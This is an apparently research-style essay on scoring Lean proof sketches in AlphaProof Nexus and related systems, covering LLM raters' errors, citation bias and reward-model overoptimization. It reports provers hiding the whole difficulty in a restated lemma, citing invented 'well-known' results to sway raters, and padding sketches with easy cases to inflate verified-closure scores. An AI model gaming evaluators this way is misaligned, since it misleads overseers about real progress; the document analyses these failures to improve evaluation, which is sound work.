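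GPT-5 was right about 41 of the 48 proofs, but every proof it accepted was wrong. This is a general problem when good candidates are rare. If 1 proof in 100 is correct and a judge accepts all the correct ones and 15 percent of the others, only about 1 in 16 of the proofs it accepts is correct. Promising sketches may be at least as rare in a search on an open problem, so a few weak sketches that happen to impress the raters could take up many of the top places.

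### Finished proofs and unfinished sketches

All the proof-judging experiments above used finished proofs, or at least texts that their writers presented as finished, while Davies, Alcock and Jones used summaries and written answers. No judge in these studies ranked Lean files with open gaps, so the evidence for the raters in AlphaProof Nexus is indirect.

A sketch that compiles should be easier to judge in one respect than a proof in ordinary language, where any sentence can contain an error. Lean has already checked every step of the sketch except the gaps, which are visible, so the rater can concentrate on whether the statements in the gaps are true and how hard they would be to prove.

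Answering those questions, however, can be as hard as proving the theorem. Some bad gaps are easy to spot. One counterexample refutes the false gap in the n³ − n example, and careful reading is enough to recognise a gap that only restates the theorem. But if a lemma is plausible and nobody knows whether it is true, the rater has to predict whether it holds, and its model may not be able to do the mathematics involved. In *SorryDB* (2026), an agent built on Flash filled 30.3 percent of a test sample of gaps from real Lean projects, so Flash may be reasonably good at recognising routine gaps. The important gaps in a sketch for an open conjecture, however, are usually not routine.

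Work on partial credit is the best available substitute for a test on sketches. The strongest model that Ma and colleagues tested scored 6 or more on fewer than 30 percent of the problems, so most of the proofs were incomplete or wrong, and the experts' grades measured how far each had got. Mahdavi and colleagues found that on these problems, a judge using grades from 0 to 7 was better than a pass-or-fail judge at finding the best of several incorrect proofs. AlphaProof Nexus has to do something close to this, because every sketch in its database is incomplete. But the experts awarded partial credit for steps towards a solution they already knew, and on an open problem nobody knows which steps lead to a proof. When Tsoukalas and colleagues examined top-rated sketches from failed searches, they found serious flaws in many.

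## Do raters reward sketches that only look nearly finished?

Tsoukalas and colleagues examined the highest-rated sketches for a random sample of problems that the full agent had failed to solve. Often, the prover had moved the core difficulty into a single helper lemma that restated the theorem slightly differently, and had left that lemma unproved. On several problems, the top sketches relied on lemmas that the prover described as established results in the mathematical literature, but the researchers checked them by hand and found that the prover had invented them.

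Restated lemmas appeared in the top-rated sketches even though the researchers had tried to prevent them. They had told the prover not to cover several steps of reasoning with one `sorry` and had shown it examples of bad sketches. They had also told the raters to treat circular reasoning as a serious flaw, and to accept gaps for routine steps but not for the central insight of a proof.

### A restated theorem in Lean

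Goldbach's conjecture, from 1742, is that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. An invented sketch for it could look like this:

```lean
lemma primes_around (n : ℕ) (hn : 2 ≤ n) :
    ∃ d : ℕ, (n - d).Prime ∧ (n + d).Prime := by
  sorry

theorem goldbach (m : ℕ) (hm : 4 ≤ m) (he : Even m) :
    ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p + q = m := by
  obtain ⟨n, rfl⟩ := he
  obtain ⟨d, h1, h2⟩ := primes_around n (by omega)
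  have hpos := h1.pos
  exact ⟨n - d, n + d, h1, h2, by omega⟩
```

The lemma states that for every n from 2 upwards, there is a distance d such that n − d and n + d are both prime. The main proof writes the even number as n + n, takes d from the lemma and uses n − d and n + d as the two primes. For the number 10, n is 5, and d = 2 gives 3 and 7. Lean checks the main proof, so the file compiles with only one gap.

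But the lemma is Goldbach's conjecture in another form. If two primes sum to 2n, they are equally far from n, and that distance is the d in the lemma. Proving the lemma is therefore essentially as hard as proving the conjecture, so the sketch is no closer to a proof than a file with only the theorem and `sorry`.

It looks much better than that file, though, because it has a clear idea (look for primes placed symmetrically around n), a named lemma, and a main proof in which every step is correct. To see the problem, a rater must notice that the conjecture also implies the lemma. That is easy here, but on a research problem the rater may have to unfold several definitions to recognize the lemma as a restatement. Adding a few easy lemmas would make the sketch look even better, because AlphaProof could prove them and so close most of the goals.

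Lean has checked that the gaps together imply the theorem, so any difficulty that the checked part hasn't resolved must be in the gaps. A good sketch divides that difficulty into parts that are each easier than the whole, while the Goldbach sketch puts all of it in a single gap.

ByteDance's Seed team describes the same fault in *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025). The team trained a model to turn proofs in ordinary language into Lean sketches and used another language model to judge the sketches. The judge must reject any sketch with a "Proof by Delegation", where the main theorem just calls a lemma that has the same goal and is itself left unproved. Its instructions include Lean examples and a warning that extra `have` lines can disguise the pattern. It must also reject a sketch if a lemma restates the entire goal without simplifying it.

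This judge has two advantages over the raters in AlphaProof Nexus. It can reject a sketch outright, while a rater can only rank it below others. It can also compare the sketch with a full proof in ordinary language, which the raters can't do for open problems because those have no trusted proof.

Sketches may often fail because their lemmas are poorly chosen. *TheoremForge* (2026), which describes a system for producing formal training data, used Gemini 3 Flash to sort 520 failed sketches by cause. The model put 79.6 percent of them down to an unreasonable division into subgoals, a category that includes steps too large to formalise. The paper treats this figure as a rough trend because the model can make mistakes. The raters in AlphaProof Nexus also run on Gemini 3.0 Flash, but their task is harder because the sketches they rate aren't already known to have failed.

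### Why a restatement is hard to define

A program could discard restated lemmas automatically if it had a precise test for them. The simplest test is whether the lemma and the theorem are identical. *MechMath* (2026) uses this test in a prover that repeatedly breaks goals into subgoals. When a subgoal produces a copy of itself, the prover treats this as no progress. The test catches only exact repeats, so it would miss the Goldbach lemma.

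Lean also has a broader kind of equality, definitional equality, which treats two statements as the same if they become identical when Lean unfolds their definitions and computes. *SemantEq* (2026) describes this as too strict for deciding whether two statements make the same mathematical claim. Definitional equality would also miss the Goldbach lemma, because unfolding definitions doesn't turn a statement about a distance d into one about two primes p and q.

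Logical equivalence is too loose a test of whether a lemma restates a theorem, because it would count every provable lemma as a restatement of every provable theorem. Two statements are equivalent if each implies the other, and any two provable statements do. For example, "2 divides n³ − n" implies "6 divides n³ − n" because the second statement is provable on its own.

Researchers who check translations of mathematics into Lean have the same problem, and some of them limit the proof methods allowed. *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024) introduced BEq+, a test of whether each of two statements can be derived from the other with a fixed set of tactics. The tactics can't freely use other library theorems, because unrelated true statements would then count as equivalent.

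Even with this restriction, the test can give wrong answers. *AIProver* (2026) points out that a theorem automation can prove by itself follows from any statement, so BEq+ accepts a special case of an easy theorem as equivalent to the theorem. *ProofBridge* (2025) notes that equivalence also depends on which tactics are permitted. A short list of tactics would probably miss the Goldbach restatement, because deriving the lemma from the conjecture requires picking the smaller of two primes. With very powerful tactics, the test would count every lemma they could prove unaided as a restatement, including the useful ones.

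For a sketch with a single gap, half of the test is unnecessary, since Lean has already checked that the lemma implies the theorem. The remaining question is whether the theorem easily implies the lemma, but the answer doesn't reliably separate bad lemmas from good ones. If the lemma is stronger than the theorem, the theorem won't easily imply it, yet the lemma may be harder to prove than the original problem. (It may also be easier, which is why mathematicians often strengthen a statement before proving it by induction.)

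An equivalent restatement can also be real progress. Factoring n³ − n turns the earlier theorem into "6 divides (n − 1)n(n + 1)", and in this form the proof is easy to see. A ban on restatements would rule out this factoring step, which solves the problem.

The Seed team's standard is that the hardest lemma should be strictly easier than the theorem. This is closer to what matters, but Lean can't compute difficulty, and on an open problem a lemma's difficulty may be unknown, so systems use rules of thumb. In *ImProver 2*, Ahuja, Rowney and colleagues (2026) trained models to rewrite finished proofs and, in one version, rewarded them for the number of separate subproofs. They had to add rules to stop trivial subgoals and duplicate wrappers from counting, and they acknowledge that some debatable decompositions still get past those rules.

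### Results that don't exist

Language models also invent theorems when they write complete proofs. *MathAdv* (2026) reports that failed Lean proofs sometimes use plausible names for library results that don't exist. Lean can't find these names, so the file doesn't compile. But if a prover states the invented result as a lemma and uses `sorry` in place of its proof, the file compiles. The prover can also add a comment that the lemma is well known, which the rater reads even though Lean ignores it.

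Raters can't distrust every such lemma, because a good sketch for a research problem may well depend on a published theorem that nobody has formalised. But since raters have instructions to accept gaps for standard facts, a convincing reference can make the core of the problem look like a routine gap. If the Goldbach sketch had the comment "a classical result on symmetric primes" above its lemma, it would have both of the flaws that Tsoukalas and colleagues found.

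There is good evidence that references influence language-model judges, though not from tests on Lean sketches. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) listed "authority bias" among the known biases of such judges and tested for it by adding book citations, website references and quotations from famous people. In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026) gave seven models true and false claims with real citations, invented ones or none. Both real and invented citations made the models hallucinate more often. The increase was largest, at 3 to 22 percentage points, when an invented citation accompanied a true claim. The prestige of the supposed publication made almost no difference.

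In a closer comparison, *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026), four open-weight models chose between pairs of answers to scientific questions without access to the cited sources. In the larger of two datasets (12,249 pairs), answers with more varied citations won more often. With a one-standard-deviation advantage in variety, an answer was 5.2 to 7.5 percentage points more likely to win, compared with 1.8 points when human researchers judged the same pairs. In the smaller dataset, people clearly marked down answers whose citations didn't match their reference lists, but the models showed no comparable effect.

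Hou and colleagues also damaged the references in one answer of each pair. Wrong years and scrambled titles made every model 5.9 to 20.1 points less likely to choose that answer. Swapping the web addresses instead, so that each title had the wrong link, caused a drop of only 2 to 4 points, which was statistically significant for only two of the four models. So these judges notice references that look wrong, but they are much less sensitive to an error that is hard to see without following a link. An invented theorem with a plausible name and a tidy statement also looks correct on the surface.

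The raters' written explanations may not reveal the problem either. *The Silent Judge* (2025) reports that judges favoured answers that researchers had labelled as expert-written, but never mentioned the labels when explaining their verdicts. Raters in AlphaProof Nexus also write a rationale for each ranking, and a rater swayed by an invented reference may still mention only strategy and soundness.

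### How much the failure analysis proves

These studies make it plausible that raters favour sketches with invented support, but the failure analysis doesn't show that they do. Tsoukalas and colleagues give no sample size or percentages. They also describe only the highest-rated sketches, and establishing a preference would require looking at lower-rated ones too.

Suppose 60 percent of the top sketches contain a restated lemma. If 60 percent of the low-rated sketches do too, the flaw doesn't affect the ratings. If 90 percent of the low-rated sketches have it, the raters are marking it down, though not enough to keep it out of the top places. The figures would suggest that raters reward the flaw only if it were rarer among low-rated sketches. The analysis does show that the raters often failed to rank such sketches low, despite their instructions.

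The sample also leaves out every problem the agent solved. Restated lemmas can appear on the way to a proof, as one did with Erdős problem 125. If they are just as common in successful searches, they may be a normal stage of the work. On the unsolved problems, the raters may have had nothing better in the database to prefer.

A fairer test would have mathematicians look for both flaws in high-rated and low-rated sketches, on solved and unsolved problems, without knowing the ratings.

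### A scale with no zero

Elo ratings only compare sketches with each other, so some sketch always ranks highest, even when all of them are worthless. The provers will spend a large share of their time on that sketch until the search reaches its limit, because the ratings don't indicate when to abandon the whole shortlist.

Each search starts by adding the original input file to the database. This file is a natural reference point because its theorem has only `sorry` for a proof. The Goldbach sketch deserves about the same rating as this file, since both leave the entire conjecture unproved.

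Comparing a sketch's rating with a blank file's could measure how much raters reward appearance. A sketch rated 400 points above the blank file should beat it in 10 out of 11 direct comparisons. If a mathematician then found that the sketch only restated the theorem, most of those 400 points would be a reward for presentation. Finding the same flaw in a top-rated sketch would be less informative without the blank file as a baseline.

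However, a high rating relative to the blank file would show only that raters consider a sketch better than nothing. They might be wrong, and even a sketch that is better than nothing might be far from a proof.

### How much of a top rating is luck?

Errors in the ratings matter most at the top, even if raters have no bias towards any kind of sketch. Raters have probably overestimated the highest-rated sketch, because a favourable error helps a sketch reach first place.

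A simple model treats each rating as the sketch's true promise plus an independent error, with both following normal distributions. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for this situation. If a sketch's rating is above average, the share of its lead that comes from true promise is, on average,

```text
Var(promise) / (Var(promise) + Var(error))
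```

If promise and error vary equally, half of a sketch's lead over the average rating reflects real promise, on average. The largest of 64 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.34 standard deviations above the mean. The standard deviation of the ratings is √2 times that of promise alone, so the highest-rated of 64 sketches is rated about 3.3 of promise's standard deviations above average. About 1.7 of these reflect real promise, and the rest are error.

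Choosing it is still much better than choosing at random, but the truly best of the 64 would be about 2.3 standard deviations above average. The result depends heavily on how large the errors are:

| Spread of error compared with spread of promise | Share of the lead due to promise | True promise of the top-rated sketch, in standard deviations above average |
|---|---|---|
| Half as large | 80% | 2.1 |
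| Equal | 50% | 1.7 |
| Twice as large | 20% | 1.0 |
| Four times as large | 6% | 0.6 |

Many of the unsolved problems may be like the cases in the last rows. If no prover can make real progress on a theorem, all the sketches for it are about equally far from a proof, so their promise hardly varies. The raters' errors don't shrink with that variation, so they determine which sketch ranks first. Some of the flaws in the failure analysis could have appeared even if the same raters were quite good at ranking sketches on easier problems.

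The leading sketch came first in the whole database, not just among the 64 on the shortlist. If promise and rating error have equal spreads, the best-looking of 3,000 independent sketches would be about 2.5 standard deviations above average in promise, and error would raise its score by about the same amount.

Repeated matches average out errors that vary from call to call, but they don't correct a mistake that the raters' shared model makes every time. Edited copies of a highly rated sketch can also inherit a flaw that raised its rating, which violates the calculation's assumption that sketches are independent.

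### When harder selection makes things worse

In the simple model, a higher-rated sketch is always better on average, so stricter selection always helps, though by less than the ratings suggest. Gao and colleagues found that in practice, strict selection on an imperfect score can lower the true quality of the result.

They studied reward models, which predict which of two answers people would prefer. Because human judgements are expensive, a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people, and its scores counted as the true ones. The researchers trained smaller models, called proxies, to imitate its preferences. A language model then wrote n answers to a prompt, and the proxy picked the one it scored highest. As n increased, the true score of the chosen answer rose at first and later fell, following the formula

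```text
true score = d × (α − β × d),   where d = √(log n − (n − 1)/n)
```

Here d measures how far selection has moved the answers from what the model normally writes, and the logarithm is natural. The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The true score peaks when d reaches α/(2β) and then declines, while the proxy's score keeps rising. d grows slowly with the number of candidates, from about 1.8 for the best of 64 answers to about 2.6 for the best of 3,000. Larger proxies and more training comparisons gave better true scores.

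Independent normal errors can't produce this decline, so Gao and colleagues concluded that either the errors had a different distribution or something else was wrong with the proxies. One possibility is a systematic fault that selection exploits. In a proof search, overrating restated lemmas could be such a fault. A prover can write any number of neat restatements of a theorem, but real progress on an open problem is rare. If raters overrate restatements, a longer search will produce increasingly impressive ones, which could displace a rougher sketch with a useful idea.

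Gao and colleagues found little sign that a stronger writing model exploits a weak rater more than a weaker one does. They compared models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The true score peaked at almost the same point for both, and the gap between the proxy rater's score and the true score was nearly the same. But both were GPT-3 models writing short answers, so the result may not apply to provers that revise a long Lean file many times and can see the ratings of earlier attempts.

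More recent work suggests that the benefit of extra comparisons grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter model providing the true scores and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then used them to select from up to 8,192 answers. The best achievable improvement in the true score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. By that rule, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million would increase that improvement by only about 40 percent.

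Aouad and colleagues describe the task as surprisingly similar to picking the largest of many normally distributed numbers from noisy comparisons, which is close to the simple model above. Their theory assumes a set of comparisons fixed without knowledge of the true scores, whereas AlphaProof Nexus uses earlier results to choose its matches and may learn faster. Their labels depended on the true scores even when random noise changed about a third of them, so the errors tended to average out. Raters lack this advantage, and if they share a bias toward restated lemmas, more matches will only measure that bias more precisely.

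## Could a score computed by the proof checker replace the raters?

Invented references and well-written plans could not raise a score based only on what Lean has checked. Tsoukalas and colleagues used raters because, in their view, evaluating a formal proof gives "only discrete signals". Lean's result for a whole file is discrete, but its output also shows which goals inside an unfinished proof already have proofs, and a program can turn this into a number. AlphaProof Nexus already collects this information. Its example prompt gives the prover a count of the goals AlphaProof has proved in a sketch (3 of 5), but the count does not directly affect the sketch's fitness.

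### Verified closure

*ProofEvolve* (Ye, Guan and colleagues, August 2026) describes an evolutionary Lean prover whose fitness is a number of this kind, called verified closure. The paper came out three months after AlphaProof Nexus.

ProofEvolve stores an unfinished proof as a graph of goals, with the theorem at the top. A step reduces a goal to subgoals, and Lean checks that the subgoals together imply the goal. A goal may have several steps below it, which are alternative ways to prove it, and only one of them has to succeed. A step succeeds only if all its subgoals have proofs. Every goal and every step has a value, written ρ:

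```text
ρ(goal) = 1                           if the goal has a complete proof
          0                           if it is open and has no steps below it
          the highest ρ of its steps  otherwise

ρ(step) = w₁ × ρ(subgoal 1) + … + wₖ × ρ(subgoal k)
```

The weights w are positive and add up to 1. Ye and colleagues use equal weights, so the value of a step is the average of its subgoals' values. The score of the graph is the value of the theorem.

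The earlier theorem that 6 divides n³ − n has one subgoal for divisibility by 2 and one for divisibility by 3. Once the prover proves the first, the theorem's value is 1/2. If the prover then splits the second into three cases, according to the remainder when n is divided by 3, and proves one of them, the second subgoal's value is 1/3 and the theorem's is (1 + 1/3)/2, or 2/3. If the prover also adds a different step for the theorem, with two subgoals, and proves one of those, the new step's value is 1/2. The theorem stays at 2/3 because a goal takes the value of its best step.

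The score reaches 1 only when the proof is complete. An open goal can have the value 1 only if the subgoals of one of its steps average 1, which requires each of those subgoals to have the value 1. The same argument applies to those subgoals, and because the graph has no loops, it ends at goals with no steps below them. An open goal with no steps has the value 0, so these last goals must all have proofs, and therefore the original goal has one too.

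The score also never falls as the graph grows, because a new step adds another possible way to prove a goal, and a proved goal stays proved.

ProofEvolve uses the score to decide which graphs to keep and which to use as parents. It sorts the graphs into cells by their depth, their main type of tactic and the part of a lemma library they draw on. Each cell holds one graph, which a new graph replaces only if its score is strictly higher. This protects unusual approaches somewhat more than AlphaProof Nexus does, where every sketch competes for the same 64 places. The chance of choosing a graph as a parent is proportional to e^(ρ/τ), where τ is a constant. If τ were 0.2, for example, a graph with a score of 0.9 would be about seven times as likely to be chosen as one with 0.5.

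Within the parent, the search works on the open goal whose proof would raise the theorem's value the most. A language model proposes a way to split or prove that goal, applies a library lemma, or repairs an earlier proposal that Lean rejected.

### What the benchmark results show

Ye and colleagues compared ProofEvolve with other provers on three sets of competition problems. They ran all the systems below on the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, with matched budgets. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, averaged over three runs.

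| System | PutnamBench | IMO-LeanProofBench | CombiBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofEvolve | 71.2 | 53.3 | 49.0 | 57.8 |
| LEAP | 64.7 | 36.7 | 50.0 | 50.5 |
| Hilbert | 55.5 | 33.3 | 49.0 | 45.9 |

*LEAP* (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026) is the most informative comparison, because it also stores proofs as a graph of goals but has no numerical score. It uses a depth-first search, which follows one approach until it fails and then backs up. A language model reviews each proposed split of a goal and rejects it if the subgoals are irrelevant, no easier than the original goal or unlikely to lead to a proof.

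ProofEvolve's lead depends on how well the rerun of LEAP represents that system. ProofEvolve solved 53.3 percent of the problems, and the rerun solved 36.7 percent. Kung and colleagues report that LEAP with Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 70 percent of what appears to be the same set of 60 olympiad problems, with 83.3 percent on the basic half and 56.7 percent on the advanced half. The choice of model and the budget may therefore matter more than the difference between the two search methods.

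Even if the lead is real, it may not come from the score. ProofEvolve also carries proved lemmas from one problem to the next, and LEAP doesn't. In a test on artificial families of related theorems, ProofEvolve solved 19.8 percent with a growing library and 7.3 percent when the library was emptied before each theorem.

Ye and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time and ran each version five times on the 60 olympiad problems. The full system solved 32 on average, compared with 11 when it couldn't split goals, 14 when it couldn't reuse proved results and 9 when it couldn't repair failed steps. All three are ways of generating new steps. No version kept all three and removed the score, for example by choosing parents at random, so the experiment doesn't measure what verified closure contributes.

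They also plotted the score during the search. It climbed to 1 in successful runs and levelled off below 1 in failed runs, but the score's definition guarantees that the runs end this way. It would be more useful to test whether the score halfway through a search predicts success.

One result suggests that a score computed by the proof checker may be a poor predictor of whether a sketch will lead to a finished proof. Ye and colleagues tested several open-weight models with four budgets, the largest eight times the smallest. GLM-5.1 made about 4.3 Lean-checked steps per problem with the largest budget and about 1.0 with the smallest. Yet over three runs of the whole problem set, it produced three successful proofs with the smallest budget, four and five with the two in between, and three with the largest. The number of accepted steps is not the same as verified closure, and some of the longer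 runs crashed without a recorded result. Still, a search can evidently accumulate many correct steps without getting closer to a finished proof.

### Nine easy cases and Goldbach's conjecture

A sketch of Goldbach's conjecture could split it into ten cases. The first nine state that each of the even numbers 4, 6, 8, ..., 20 is the sum of two primes. The tenth states that every even number from 22 upwards is the sum of two primes. Lean accepts the split because the ten cases together imply the conjecture, and any prover can prove the first nine. If each case has equal weight, the sketch scores 0.9.

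The tenth case is the conjecture again with a few small numbers removed, so the sketch has made no real progress. The prover can repeat the trick on the tenth case by proving the cases from 22 to 38 and leaving everything from 40 upwards unproved. The tenth case then has the value 0.9, and the whole sketch scores 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. Another round gives 0.999. ProofEvolve doesn't let a goal be its own subgoal, but that rule doesn't prevent the trick, because each new version of the hard case is a slightly different statement.

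The score can also misdirect the search. Suppose the same graph contains a promising alternative with two open lemmas. Proving one of them would raise that approach's score only to 0.5 and leave the theorem's at 0.9, while proving the tenth case would raise the theorem's score to 1. The search therefore ignores the alternative and keeps working on the tenth case, which is as hard as Goldbach's conjecture itself. Repeated failure doesn't change this, because the score never falls.

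A rater that follows its instructions in AlphaProof Nexus should rank this sketch near the bottom, about level with a blank file, because the instructions penalise brute-force calculation and don't accept a gap that contains the central insight. The failure analysis showed that raters often miss a restated theorem, but a rater might catch the one in this sketch, whereas equal weights always give the sketch a high score.

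Verified closure, by contrast, undervalues good ideas that are still unproved. The original sketch for n³ − n has two easy gaps, but it scores 0, the same as a blank file, until one of them is proved. The draft with the false claim about divisibility by 4 also starts at 0. If a prover completes the part about divisibility by 3, both drafts rise to 0.5, although the original is nearly finished and the other can't be completed.

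In return, an invented theorem adds nothing to the score until someone proves it, even if the comment above it makes it sound famous. The score is also the same every time, and computing it takes no language-model calls.

### Counting the gaps that AlphaProof closes

AlphaProof Nexus could more simply score a sketch by the share of its goals that AlphaProof has proved. The Goldbach sketch would again get 9 out of 10. The score would also depend on AlphaProof's small search budget, so it would largely measure how many of the goals are easy.

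The share of goals proved can also fall just as the prover finds the right approach, as may have happened in the successful search on Erdős problem 125. AlphaProof had proved three of the four lemmas when the prover broke up the last one, and the final sketch had six goals, all proved. If the sketch already had those six goals just after the split, with only the original three proved, the share would have dropped from 75 to 50 percent.

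Verified closure would have stayed at 0.75, because the new subgoals count only towards the lemma they came from. That is better than a drop, but the score still doesn't reflect the idea that led to the proof. A good rater could have recognised the improvement before AlphaProof proved any of the new lemmas.

AlphaProof's disproofs could be more useful than its count of proofs. If it disproves a subgoal, any step that relies on that subgoal is a dead end, and a program could set the step's value to 0. The draft with the 4 in it would then lose its score. This change would remove the guarantee that the score never falls, but the score should fall in this case.

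### Estimating the steps that remain

AlphaProof's own search instead uses an estimate of how many tactics a proof still needs, which Hubert and colleagues trained its network to make. When a goal splits into several subgoals, the estimate for the whole goal is the number of tactics in the longest branch, rather than the sum or average across branches.

If each of the nine small Goldbach cases needed 3 tactics and the tenth needed 300, the estimate would be about 300, and adding more easy cases wouldn't improve it. The search converts the estimate to a value between 0 and 1:

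```text
value = γ^(remaining tactics − 1)
```

If γ is 0.99, for example, each of the nine easy cases has a value of 0.98 and the tenth has 0.05. Taking the lowest value gives the sketch 0.05, while averaging all ten would give 0.89.

AlphaProof also favours the subgoal that looks hardest, since proving the others is pointless if that one fails. Under verified closure with equal weights, proving any of the ten cases adds the same 0.1. Hubert and colleagues note that counting the longest branch encourages AlphaProof to split a goal into parts of similar difficulty, which a good proof sketch should also do.

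The weakness is that someone has to estimate the difficulty of the tenth case. Hubert and colleagues left failed attempts out of the training data, so AlphaProof's network learned how long proofs are for goals it could prove. It had little chance to learn to recognize goals that nobody can prove, and it could greatly underestimate the difficulty of a short statement such as Goldbach's conjecture. Tsoukalas and colleagues also ran AlphaProof alone on the nine Erdős problems, with about 64 hours of chip time for each, and it proved none of them. Its estimates for goals of that difficulty are therefore extrapolations.

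*LeanProgress* (2025) uses a similar prediction to help people write proofs. Its tool shows the estimated number of remaining steps next to each suggested tactic. These estimates are a reasonable way to choose between tactics for a theorem known to be provable, but they don't help much in deciding whether an open lemma is true.

### Scoring the change from parent to child

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *IneqAgent*, combine Lean's output with a language model's judgement. IneqAgent proves inequalities in Lean. It builds a tree of partial proofs in which each child adds lemmas to its parent. A finished proof gets a reward of 1 and a failed attempt gets 0. For a partial proof that Lean accepts, the reward is

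```text
reward = 0.5 × Lean-based score + 0.5 × language model's score
```

The Lean-based score comes from a fixed table of points. A child gets 0.35 for compiling, 0.10 for changing the text and 0.05 for each new line that introduces a lemma or similar step, up to 0.20. It loses 0.04 for each remaining `sorry`, up to 0.20, and gains or loses points if the number of gaps has changed.

For the other half, a language model compares the child with its parent and scores the progress from 0 to 1. Its input also includes the theorem and Lean's report on the child. A small credible step should get 0.25, a substantial one 0.5, and a step that resolves most of the remaining work 0.75. The instructions rule out credit for longer text, cosmetic edits and unsupported claims.

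Suppose the parent has one gap, and a child adds the nine easy Goldbach cases but still has one gap. This padded child's Lean-based score is 0.35 + 0.10 + 0.20 − 0.04 = 0.61, while a child that adds a single useful lemma gets only 0.46. If the language model gives the padded child 0 and the useful one 0.5, their rewards are about 0.31 and 0.48, so the useful child gets the higher reward. If the model gives both 0.5, the padded child does.

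IneqAgent handles repeated failure better than either verified closure or the ratings in AlphaProof Nexus. A partial proof's value is its average reward over all attempts that passed through it, including failures. If it starts with a reward of 0.6 and the next five attempts to extend it fail, its average drops to 0.1. IneqAgent also penalizes attempts that make no progress, but He and colleagues count almost any edit that compiles as progress, so a prover can avoid the penalty by adding easy lemmas.

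Their experiments don't isolate the language model's score either. They tested four versions on 186 inequalities, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash:

| Version | Problems solved | Mean model cost per solved problem |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent with Lean feedback | 168 (90.32%) | 4.67 cents |
| With tree search | 170 (91.40%) | 2.23 cents |
| With symbolic computation | 170 (91.40%) | 2.85 cents |
| With both | 175 (94.09%) | 1.36 cents |

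With tree search, the basic agent solved two more problems and the version with symbolic computation solved five more. But the experiment switched the whole search on or off at once, including the branching, the Lean-based score and the language model's score, so it doesn't show their separate effects. The basic agent had also already solved 90 percent of the problems, which left little room for any scoring method to show an advantage.

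### Using raters to set the weights

The scores differ most clearly on the Goldbach sketch:

| Signal | Result for the Goldbach sketch | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Verified closure, equal weights | 0.9 | Difficulty and truth of open goals |
| Share of goals AlphaProof has proved | 9 out of 10 | Value of splitting a hard gap |
| AlphaProof's estimate of remaining tactics | Depends on the tenth case | Goals unlike those it learned to prove |
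| IneqAgent's reward | About 0.31 if the model gives no credit for padding | Errors in the model's judgement |
| Raters' ranking | Near the bottom if they follow instructions | Whether even the best sketch is worthless |

Lean can establish that a subgoal has a proof, but someone still has to judge how much of the theorem's difficulty that subgoal contains. It would be natural to use that judgement to set the weights in verified closure. If a rater gave the tenth Goldbach case a weight of 0.99 and divided the remaining 0.01 among the other nine, the sketch would score 0.01 instead of 0.9. The score would still reach 1 only for a complete proof, and it would never fall as long as the weights stayed fixed.

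A rater could get the weights wrong, especially for a lemma that restates the theorem in unfamiliar terms. But its mistakes would change only the credit for results that Lean had verified, because an unproved lemma would earn nothing. For the same reason, even a new sketch with an excellent plan would start at 0, which is the main drawback. The search would need raters' comparisons, or a filter like the one in LEAP, to decide which new sketches deserve a first attempt.

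## Does Elo-guided search find more proofs for the money?

Using raters saves money only if it cuts spending on provers by more than the raters cost. If raters add 25 percent to the price of each episode, the search has to find a proof in 20 percent fewer episodes to break even. After their main run, Tsoukalas and colleagues compared the costs of their four agents on the nine Erdős problems that the full agent had solved. The basic agent, whose provers work alone without ratings or AlphaProof, also solved all nine. On the six problems in the main comparison, the full agent was two to five times cheaper than the basic agent on two and about twice as expensive on the other four.

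### Counting attempts and dollars

The researchers ran agents C and D, whose provers share sketches, ten times on each problem, with ten provers each time. The provers of the basic agent and agent B share nothing, so the researchers ran 100 of them separately on each problem and grouped them into teams afterwards. A team succeeds if any member finds a proof. The same 100 runs give results for single provers and for teams of three, six and ten.

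The cost of a successful team is everything its members spent by the time one of them found a proof. Under this rule, a team can be cheaper than a single prover even if its members share nothing. Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) give an invented example in *h1*. A prover has an 80 percent chance of finding a proof for $1 and a 10 percent chance of finding one for $100, and otherwise it fails after spending $100. A successful single prover costs $12 on average. With two provers, there is a 96 percent chance that at least one finishes for $1 and stops the other. The average cost of success falls to $8, and the success rate rises from 90 to 99 percent. The basic agent gets this benefit without any ratings, so sharing and rating sketches have to improve on it.

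The dollar figures include the tokens used by both provers and raters but exclude AlphaProof, which cost about $60 per problem. They are based on the rate for prompts of up to 200,000 tokens, regardless of prompt length, although Gemini 3.1 Pro costs twice as much per input token for longer prompts.

A bigger problem is that the averages include only the teams and attempts that found a proof. Suppose an attempt costs $300 whether or not it succeeds. An agent that succeeds half the time costs $600 per proof, and one that succeeds one time in ten costs $3,000, but the comparison would list both at $300. The omission matters even more for the main run, which found nine proofs across 353 problems. At $300 per problem, the run would have cost about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 per proof.

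### Problem 125 and the rest

Moalla and colleagues averaged the published success rates for the six problems. The table lists problem 125, which concerns sums of numbers with restricted digits in base 3 and base 4, separately because its results differ so much from the others.

| Agent | All six problems | Problem 125 | The other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, teams of three | 63% | 3% | 75% |
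| Basic, teams of ten | 82% | 10% | 96% |
| Full agent, ten provers | 72% | 50% | 76% |

With ten provers each, the basic agent solved the other five problems much more reliably than the full agent. With teams of three, it matched the full agent's success rate on those five, at an average of $191 per success instead of $317. The full agent was cheaper on one of the five, problem 138, so it compared even less favorably on the remaining four.

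On problem 125, the full agent succeeded in five of its ten attempts, and one of the basic agent's ten teams succeeded. Counting failures would make the full agent's advantage on this problem larger than the published costs indicate. But with so few attempts, a difference in success at least this large would appear about 14 percent of the time even if the two agents had the same chance of success. The basic agent's average cost for a team of ten on this problem also comes from a single successful team.

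Tsoukalas and colleagues also measured elapsed time, with a limit of 48 hours, and found much the same pattern. The full agent was substantially faster than the basic agent and agent B on problems 125 and 138, which could matter to someone who wants an answer quickly and doesn't mind paying more.

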